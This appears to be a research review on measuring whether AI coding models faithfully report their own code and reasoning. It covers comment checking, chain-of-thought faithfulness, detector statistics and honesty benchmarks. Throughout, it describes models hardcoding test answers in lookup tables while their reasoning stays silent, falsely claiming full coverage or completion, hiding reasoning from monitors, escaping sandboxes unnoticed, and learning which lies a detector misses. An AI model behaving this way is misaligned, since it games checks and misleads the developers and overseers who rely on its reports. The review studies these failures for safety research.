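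In two model families, adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% and from 61% to 51%. Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks, so a model that writes better code doesn't necessarily describe its reasoning more faithfully.

Like the experiments that inserted another model's comments, this test shows whether a model follows the text in its context, not whether the model's own reasoning is complete.

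### Contradictions without a hint

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A, and repeated each question ten times. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was far less accurate on one version and its errors matched a general preference for "yes" or "no" on questions of that type.

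Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time giving the reason that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the model applied a different rule to each question without mentioning it.

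| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

The test detects one kind of bias on factual questions, so the low rates don't show that the rest of the models' reasoning was faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues describe this kind of consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Some contradictions may also not be signs of unfaithful reasoning, since the wording of a question could affect which facts a model recalls. But in 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument and not the facts, which recall can't explain.

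They also found false claims within the reasoning itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number n for which a certain equation has a solution. It tried one example with n = 2, which didn't work, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out all larger values, though its reasoning contains no such examination. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct, so checking the answer alone would have missed the false claim. Coding agents similarly overstate their checks in their work reports.

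### What a faithful chain must do

Jia and colleagues give a definition that helps to place these tests and to compare them with comment checking. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. They require three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who reads the reasoning can predict the answer with little doubt.
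- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Once someone knows the reasoning, the prompt should tell them almost nothing more about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing C changes A.

An unmentioned hint violates completeness because it helps predict the answer even after one has read the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it tests necessity. A chain of thought can satisfy one property and fail the others. For example, reasoning that a model makes up to justify an already fixed answer can predict that answer perfectly, even though changing the reasoning would not change the answer.

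Agreement between a comment and its code is closest to sufficiency, because a reader can predict much of what a program does from an accurate, detailed comment. This would be equally true if a stranger had written the comment a year later, so agreement is no evidence of completeness or necessity, which both depend on how the code was written. Agreement doesn't guarantee sufficiency either, because a comment can be true but too vague for a reader to predict much from it.

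### A function that stores the test answers

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that counts the prime numbers up to n. The model can see three tests, which use n = 10, 100 and 1,000. It writes this:

```
def count_primes(n):
    answers = {10: 4, 100: 25, 1000: 168}
    return answers[n]
```

The function contains a lookup table, a stored list of inputs and their results. It passes all three tests and raises an error for any other n. We assume that the model copied the expected answers from the tests, as the code suggests.

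An accurate comment would be "Look up the stored answer for 10, 100 or 1000." A false one would be "Count the primes up to n with a sieve", a sieve being a standard method that crosses out multiples. Separately, the model's chain of thought may include its decision to copy the answers, or it may discuss only how to build a sieve. Together these give four combinations:

| | Reasoning includes the copying | Reasoning discusses only a sieve |
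|---|---|---|
| **Accurate comment** | The shortcut appears in both texts | The shortcut appears only in the comment |
| **False comment** | The shortcut appears only in the reasoning | The shortcut appears in neither text |

None of the four requires anything unusual. The model might reason about sieves, write the table anyway, and then add an accurate comment by reading the finished code. Or the user might supply the sentence about the sieve as part of the task. The model could then state in its reasoning that it will copy the answers, fill in the body, and leave the user's sentence in place.

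An accurate comment can accompany reasoning about a sieve, so descriptive accuracy isn't sufficient for process faithfulness. It isn't necessary either, because a false comment can accompany reasoning that includes the copying and is otherwise faithful. Reasoning that includes the copying could still be unfaithful if the model gave a false reason for it, such as writing that it stored the answers because a sieve would be too slow when it did so only to pass the tests.

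A detector that compares comments with code would flag the false comment whatever the reasoning contained. It would not flag the accurate comment, even though that comment reveals the shortcut. It would also accept "Returns 25 when n is 100", which is true but doesn't mention the table. DocPrism removes this kind of mismatch, an under-promise, from its results.

All four combinations are possible, but some may be much more common than others. If models that omit a shortcut from their reasoning usually omit it from their comments too, comment checks could still help detect unfaithful reasoning. Testing this would require checking both the reasoning and the comments for the same programs.

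### Lookup tables in practice

Jia and colleagues produced lookup tables of this kind by having Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repair faulty programs. They gave the models some of the tests and rewarded them for passing those tests. The paper's example prompt includes an instruction not to store the test inputs in a table.

The models soon passed nearly all the visible tests. On hidden tests, the smaller model's pass rate levelled off at about 32%, while lookup tables became more common. After ordinary training, the models almost never revealed in their reasoning that they used lookup tables.

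In one case, the program had to determine whether a small pattern occurred in a larger grid. In its reasoning, the model repeated general remarks about unhandled edge cases, such as an empty list, and mentioned none of the test inputs. It then wrote a program that checked whether the input matched one of the eight visible tests and, if so, returned the stored answer for that test. A person who read only the reasoning would have expected an ordinary fix.

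Jia and colleagues changed the training so that only the text of the reasoning directly shaped the updates to the model. The models then disclosed their lookup tables much more often, but still wrote them. A model's behavior and its disclosure of that behavior are therefore partly separate problems.

The experiment's main measure counted a lookup table as disclosed if lookup code appeared anywhere in the reasoning, so a model could qualify by drafting its program there without explaining anything. Results were similar when a language model judged whether the reasoning revealed the strategy. The experiment shows that ordinary debugging talk can precede a lookup table, but not how often this happens in everyday use, because the models were small and had a strong incentive to cheat. Jia and colleagues also didn't examine the comments in the finished programs, so their results don't show which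 of the four combinations were common.

### Correct reasoning with faulty code, and the reverse

Reasoning and code also disagree when nobody is encouraging the model to cheat. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, collected 1,023 programs with their chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They ran each program's tests and had people judge whether its chain of thought was correct. The tasks came from CoderEval, a set of single functions from real projects, and from SWE-bench feature requests, which often involve several files.

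| Tasks | Correct chains | Code failed anyway | Programs that passed | Chain was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval | 182 | 12 (7%) | 195 | 25 (13%) |
| SWE-bench features | 59 | 44 (75%) | 15 | 0 |
| Both | 241 | 56 (23%) | 210 | 25 (12%) |

The paper reports that 18.5% of correct chains of thought led to faulty code, but the counts in its table give 23%. Its other main figure, that 11.9% of correct programs came with a faulty chain, matches the counts.

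The overall rate combines two sets of tasks with very different results. A correct plan usually produced a working program when the model had to write one function, but three quarters of correct plans ended in failure when it had to add a feature to a large project. Those failures show that the model had trouble carrying out its plans, not necessarily that the plans were unfaithful.

A faulty chain followed by a correct program is more suggestive. Unless the fault didn't matter, something other than the stated steps must have contributed to the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its general knowledge and the context instead, which would be another form of silent correction.

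The labels may be biased, however, because the people who judged the chains of the failed programs could see the test results. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, they labelled all 70 chains with passing programs as correct and all 160 with failing programs as incorrect. Such perfect agreement is unlikely if they judged the reasoning independently of the outcome.

Some chains of thought are also too vague to judge. One task was to remove the trailing separator (the slash at the end of a folder name) from each name in a list. The model planned to "remove the trailing OS separator", and its code removed every slash at the end of a name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the code failed because the tests may have expected it to remove only one. The plan doesn't specify how many slashes to remove, so we can't tell whether the code agrees with it.

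Comparing a model's chain of thought with its code is essentially comment checking, with the chain of thought in place of the comment. Like comment checking, it can detect a mismatch, but a match doesn't show that the reasoning produced the code.

### The case for checking comments anyway

The best argument for using comments is that they can be checked definitively against the code. Anyone can call `count_primes(20)`, see the error and conclude that the comment about the sieve is false. Tests of process faithfulness have no comparable standard, and their results can conflict. One of Jia and colleagues' measures of necessity compares a model's answers with and without access to its reasoning. It ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B above Qwen3-8B, while the hint test ranked them in the opposite order.

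Like comment checking, most faithfulness tests compare one piece of a model's output with another. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that many of these tests measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation matches its inner workings. If they are right, no direct measurement of faithfulness exists, so comment checking isn't a crude substitute for one.

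A false comment also matters whatever its cause. Someone who believes that `count_primes` uses a sieve will call it with other numbers, and the function will fail whether the model misread its code, failed to update the comment or concealed a shortcut. All three are failures of reporting, and a developer can count them without determining the model's reasoning.

Comment checks also work on models whose reasoning outsiders can't edit, because the checks need only the finished program and its comments. Han and colleagues restricted their main results to open models because the companies behind closed ones often prevent such edits. When the researchers tried to insert the flawed arguments through ordinary conversation instead, the models often treated them as the user's words.

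### Describing code by reading it

The main objection is that a model can describe code without knowing how it came to write it. In the study by Kang and colleagues, GPT-4 accurately documented other people's functions about four fifths of the time. A model may use the same skill when it accurately describes its own function. To write the accurate comment on `count_primes`, the model only needs to be able to read a three-line function.

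To show that a model has special knowledge of itself, researchers need to compare its self-description with one that doesn't depend on such knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this for predictions about behaviour. They ran models through nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pressure, misusing a tool or lying. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways, and compared the predictions with answers to similar questions that weren't about the model itself.

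The models' predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. More advanced models had no detectable advantage in knowledge specific to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that asking a model what it would do mostly reveals a general theory of AI assistants, biased in the model's favour.

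Training models on records of their own behaviour taught them some narrow self-predictions, but it changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict, and the improvement didn't carry over widely to other behaviour.

Predicting a general tendency is different from explaining a program that the model has just written. When a coding agent writes a comment, it can usually still read its reasoning and earlier steps, which an outsider may not have. But consulting that record is also a form of reading. If the record contains only remarks about edge cases, as in the grid example, the model can't learn from it why the lookup table is there.

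The same kind of control would work for comments. Researchers could have a model describe a program it wrote, then have an equally capable model describe the same program without seeing the first model's reasoning. If both descriptions are equally accurate, the accuracy reflects skill at reading code. If the first model's description is more accurate, that would suggest it drew on more than this skill. Researchers could then give the second model the first model's written reasoning to test whether that explains the difference.

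A detector can't check comments about purpose against the code, because the reasons they give aren't in the code. These comments therefore don't get around the objection, even though they would reveal more about the process than any other part of a comment.

### Reasoning that goes unwritten

Many developers rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. To catch the lookup table, a monitor needs the reasoning to mention it, but the rest of the reasoning can be incomplete.

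In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered monitoring a model's chain of thought promising, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last. OpenAI found in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI also reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning when told to. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide anything from a monitor.

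Newer results are less favourable. In December 2026, AISI announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model AISI tested managed only problems that take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the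 result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted.

OpenAI's November 2026 study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to their internal design improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

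The effect is already visible in a released model. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

This trend makes it more useful to check comments, code and logs. Even if a model writes no reasoning before producing `count_primes`, a test with n = 20 will expose a false comment. But such checks can't replace the reasoning a monitor would have read. A reader can learn from an accurate comment that the function contains a table, but not whether the model would have hidden the table if it had expected nobody to look.

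Monitors that don't read a model's reasoning have also become less reliable. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor examined only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

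Training may be able to reverse some of the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. The reasoning also became more consistent with the output. However, this result concerns the chain of thought rather than code comments, and rewarding a model for accurate comments might only teach it to read its finished code more carefully.

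## From detector alarms to a rate of misreporting

A detector misses some false statements and flags some true ones, so its flag rate isn't the rate at which a model misdescribes its code. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' output.

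### Correcting the flag rate

The correction uses the detector's sensitivity (another name for recall, the share of false statements that it flags) and its specificity (the share of true statements that it leaves unflagged). If the "true rate" is the share of statements that are actually false, then

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

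true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

FaithDetector, which checks coding agents' work reports, has a sensitivity of 0.870 and a specificity of 0.978 for individual claims. About 20% of the claims in its evaluation were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues don't calculate how it would perform at other rates of unfaithful claims, but anyone can do so by assuming that the same sensitivity and specificity hold for new claims. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 claims.

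| | 20% of claims unfaithful | 2% of claims unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 2,000 | 200 |
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 1,740 | 174 |
| Faithful claims flagged | 179 | 220 |
| Flag rate | 19.2% | 3.9% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91% | 44% |

At a true rate of 20%, the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the flag rate is almost right. At 2%, most alarms are false and the flag rate is about twice the true rate.

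The formula turns the 3.9% flag rate back into 2% only if the specificity is known very accurately. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 42 of 1,872 faithful claims, so the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is about 1.7% to 3.0%. With a flag rate of 3.9%, those two limits give corrected rates of 2.7% and 1.1%. If the false alarm rate on new claims were 4%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero.

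The correction also fails when a detector raises no alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer transactions that flagged nothing in one dataset, although it was known to miss most kinds of defect. A flag rate near zero from such a detector provides almost no information about the true rate.

According to the same study, claim-level and report-level rates should not be mixed. FaithDetector's specificity of 0.978 is for single claims, and the reports in its evaluation had about six labelled claims each. If false alarms are independent, a report with six faithful claims has about a 13% chance of getting at least one, so the specificity for whole reports would be only about 0.87. The claim-level figure therefore can't be used to correct a report-level flag rate.

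### When the error rates change

Sensitivity and specificity often differ between datasets, as C4RLLaMA's failure on functions from real projects showed.

A detector's error rates can also differ between the models whose work it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models judge answers to exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He summarised each judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies any error. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. A study that ranks models by how often they misdescribe their code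 therefore needs a labelled sample from each model.

The labelled sample also has to resemble the data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing both in the same way, because error rates from a sample chosen for convenience can make the correction wrong. The effect can be large, as it is for the 1.7% flag rate for agents' pull requests. Gong and colleagues selected their 600 labelled pull requests partly by score, and their formula flagged 5% of them. Correcting the 1.7% with the sensitivity and specificity from this sample gives 0.6%. Assuming instead that the shares of misaligned pull requests among the flagged (23 of 31) and unflagged ones (19 of 569) carry over gives 4.6%. Neither estimate is reliable, and Gong and colleagues caution against reading too much into the absolute rate.

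A safer method is to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged claims from the new data. The true rate is then

flag rate × share of flagged claims that are false + (1 − flag rate) × share of unflagged claims that are false.

This estimate doesn't depend on error rates measured elsewhere. Its weakness is the second term, because false claims are rare among the unflagged ones and a small sample may contain only one or two.

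### Why the published rates aren't comparable

It would be wrong to conclude from the published figures that agents misdescribe 1.7% of their pull requests but 37.24% of their work. The two studies measured different things:

| | Pull requests (1.7%) | Work reports (37.24%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A whole description, with one overall score | A whole report, judged claim by claim |
| Threshold | A score below 0.61 | At least one unfaithful claim |
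| Partial errors | Partly aligned descriptions count as aligned | One unfaithful claim is enough |
| Evidence | The description, the changed files and the task label | The conversation and the log of the agent's work |
| Agents | Five, with OpenAI Codex writing 72% of the pull requests | Those used in sessions that developers chose to publish |

The threshold alone makes a large difference. Of the 435 work reports, 57 contained three or more unfaithful claims, so if Yang and colleagues had set the threshold at three, their headline figure would have been 13% instead of 37%.

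The choice of agents matters just as much. Advani found that the rate of false success claims ranged from 13% to 89% across models. The software around a model can also change its behaviour. Parikh gave agents instructions that conflicted with a project's documentation and checked whether they pointed out the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without mentioning the conflict in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. Six replies are very few, but the result is a good reason to keep the software the same when comparing models.

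### Counting documents or claims

Counting a document as wrong if it contains one false claim makes longer documents look worse. Suppose that model A writes three claims per comment and 5% of them are false, while model B writes twelve and 2% are false. If errors are independent, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 5% | 2% |
| Comments with at least one false claim | 14% | 22% |

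Model B is more accurate claim by claim, but a larger share of its comments contain an error.

Real errors aren't independent. In the work reports, about 21% of claims were unfaithful. With six claims per report and independent errors, about three quarters of reports would have contained at least one unfaithful claim, but only 37% did because the errors clustered in some reports. One therefore can't calculate the per-claim rate from the per-report rate, or the reverse, so a study should publish both, along with the average number of claims per report.

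A model can lower its rate of misreporting per claim by adding obvious statements, such as that a function takes a list called `users`. Grading errors by severity helps show whether the important claims are accurate. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls a false completion claim "hard" if there is a concrete defect behind it, such as a missing output, and "soft" if there isn't. Two annotators agreed well on this distinction, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84.

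### Omissions

A study that counts only false statements can favour models that leave things out. Smyth and colleagues scored omissions separately in OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which agents review files and explain what their review covered. A file counts as read if the log shows that at least one line unique to it reached the agent. Even by this lenient test, the agent missed at least one file entirely in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The table shows what the final reports from those runs said about the missed files.

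| | Falsely claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| All 12 models | 52.8% | 27.5% | 80.4% |

Judged by false claims alone, Grok looks far more honest than Claude Opus 5. When omissions count too, the order reverses.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32% of them in runs that reached every file, 42% in runs with an unmentioned gap and 58% in runs with a false claim of full coverage. The rates may be higher than in ordinary work because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

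Other studies have found similar omissions. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent that had to add and remove items in a Spotify account. It made the additions, abandoned the removals after a warning, marked the task complete, and reported only the additions. Everything it reported was true, so an evaluator could find the problem only by comparing the report with the original request. In *Trilemma* (2026), which puts agents in situations where honesty conflicts with other goals, 41 of 135 agents made false claims in pursuit of one task, and another 66 misled people without saying anything false.

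Omissions are harder to count in code comments, because every comment leaves something out. OverclaimBench avoids this difficulty by using a fixed list of files. Researchers studying comments could similarly decide in advance which facts a comment must include, such as that a function deletes files, sends data elsewhere or works only for stored inputs.

### What a sound study would need

To measure how often models misdescribe their own code, researchers should have the models write programs during the experiment, since it is hard to establish who wrote the code in existing projects. Each model should also describe the other models' programs. Suppose two models have these rates of false claims:

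| | Describing A's code | Describing B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% | 4% |
| Model B | 9% | 5% |

Models A and B both make more false claims about A's code than about B's, so A's code is probably harder to describe. A's higher rate on its own code therefore does not by itself show that it misrepresents its own work. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of authorship, one can add the rates for the models' own code (6 + 5), subtract the rates for each other's code (4 + 9) and divide by two. The result is −1, so on average the models are one percentage point more accurate about their own code. This assumes that the difficulty of the code affects both models equally.

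Human programmers make a useful baseline. Xu and colleagues confirmed errors in the documentation of 11% of functions in popular projects, but that figure is a minimum, and later edits to the code probably caused many of the errors. A fairer comparison would have programmers write new documentation for the same functions, and have people check all the comments without knowing who wrote them. If a detector helps with the checking, its error rates need to be measured separately on human and model text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, measured its judge's error rates on comparisons that involved AI reviews and then applied them to pairs of human reviews, a step it describes as plausible but untested.

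The models should write some comments before the code and others after it, and a log should confirm the order. Researchers can then count abandoned plans separately from wrong descriptions of finished code.

Labels should come from running the code wherever possible, because indirect labels can be very unreliable. The audit of JITDATA rejected nearly half of the supposed inconsistencies. People would still need to confirm that each test fits its claim, and to judge the claims that can't be tested. Claims that remain unresolved should have their own category, because counting them as true would lower the measured error rate.

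Such a study would need about 1,100 independent claims per model to distinguish a false-claim rate of 2% from one of 4%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice because errors cluster.

### Honest mistakes and dishonest reports

Even an accurate error rate includes claims that the model took to be true. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose counting dishonest claims separately. For a statement p, let J(p) be 1 if the model judges p to be true when it makes its final claim, and 0 if it judges p to be false. Let R(p) be 1 if the report affirms p and 0 if it denies p. The report contains an "honesty bug" if the model was supposed to report faithfully and

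J(p) ≠ R(p) for some p.

Suppose an agent's log shows a failed test, and the agent notes the failure in its reasoning but then reports that all tests passed. If the reasoning reflects the agent's judgment, this is an honesty bug. Without the reasoning, the report is still false, but Xiao and colleagues would call the question of honesty inconclusive. Their definition excludes omissions and implied claims.

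An agent's reasoning doesn't always settle the question either. In *Trilemma*, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of the 20 then argued their doubts away, and 12 came to treat the claim as true. Those 12 might not count as dishonest under Xiao and colleagues' definition, which uses the last judgment before the claim.

When the reasoning is missing, researchers can test whether the model recognises the error in a new conversation. For the `by_age` function, they could remove the comment and ask which user comes first in the result. If the model answers "the youngest", it can read the code correctly, so its earlier claim that the oldest comes first wasn't due to a lasting misunderstanding of `sorted`. They should repeat the question, as Ren and colleagues do in their honesty benchmark, where a model counts as having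 no belief if its answers conflict. They should also ask about accurate comments, because a model that rejects everything will seem to recognise every error.

The new conversation matters because models can be worse at judging their own code in the conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated code patches they had written. Their ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when it was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same answer. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

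A model that later recognises its error could have avoided it, but may not have noticed it at the time. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied questions on which models often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. When asked separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its mistakes and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had committed to their first answer, an explanation that doesn't require intent to deceive.

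A failure to recognise the error is even harder to interpret. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. On average, 14 open models were 64.5% less successful at reaching the right answer when the error was in their own answer. But the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of errors that models had made naturally, even when those errors came from the user. They may not have known enough to see the rest, or may have failed to use what they knew. A model could also hide an error by giving the same false answer twice. The test can therefore show that some errors were avoidable, but not that the others were honest.

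### Training a model against the detector

If developers reward a model for avoiding alarms, the model may learn to write comments that are too vague to be false. "Processes the users" is true of almost any function that takes a list of users. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages omission. They propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. The accurate report should score highest. For example, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had added it in only six. An accurate report would list those six and mention the missing one, while a hedged report might drop the claim altogether.

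A model may also learn which false statements the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) assigns a value of 1 to a truthful answer, 2 to an undetected lie and −1 to a detected one. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie scores 2 − 3t on average, so lying at random scores better than telling the truth only if t is below one third. But a model that learns which lies go undetected can score 2 every time. In experiments with small Llama models, one training method produced deception rates above 85% in some conditions. It produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

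Developers can also train models to admit their errors. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. The model later admitted to hidden goals the researchers had given it, even when told to keep them secret, but it still pursued those goals as often as before. It admitted what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, so its admissions don't show that it would accurately report what it had done.

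According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which reduced its false claims. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody has tested the same models without this training, so that rate doesn't show whether it helped. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training often rewards models for appearing to finish a task, and they recommend comparing the final report with the full log.

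Training against a detector can also invalidate the correction formula. Suppose 20% of a model's claims are false, and training lowers FaithDetector's sensitivity from 0.87 to 0.30 without making the model more accurate. The flag rate falls from 19% to 8%, and the formula, which still uses the old sensitivity, estimates that only 6.6% of claims are false. To find out whether the model has improved, researchers need new labels collected after the training, preferably from people or tests that were not used in it.
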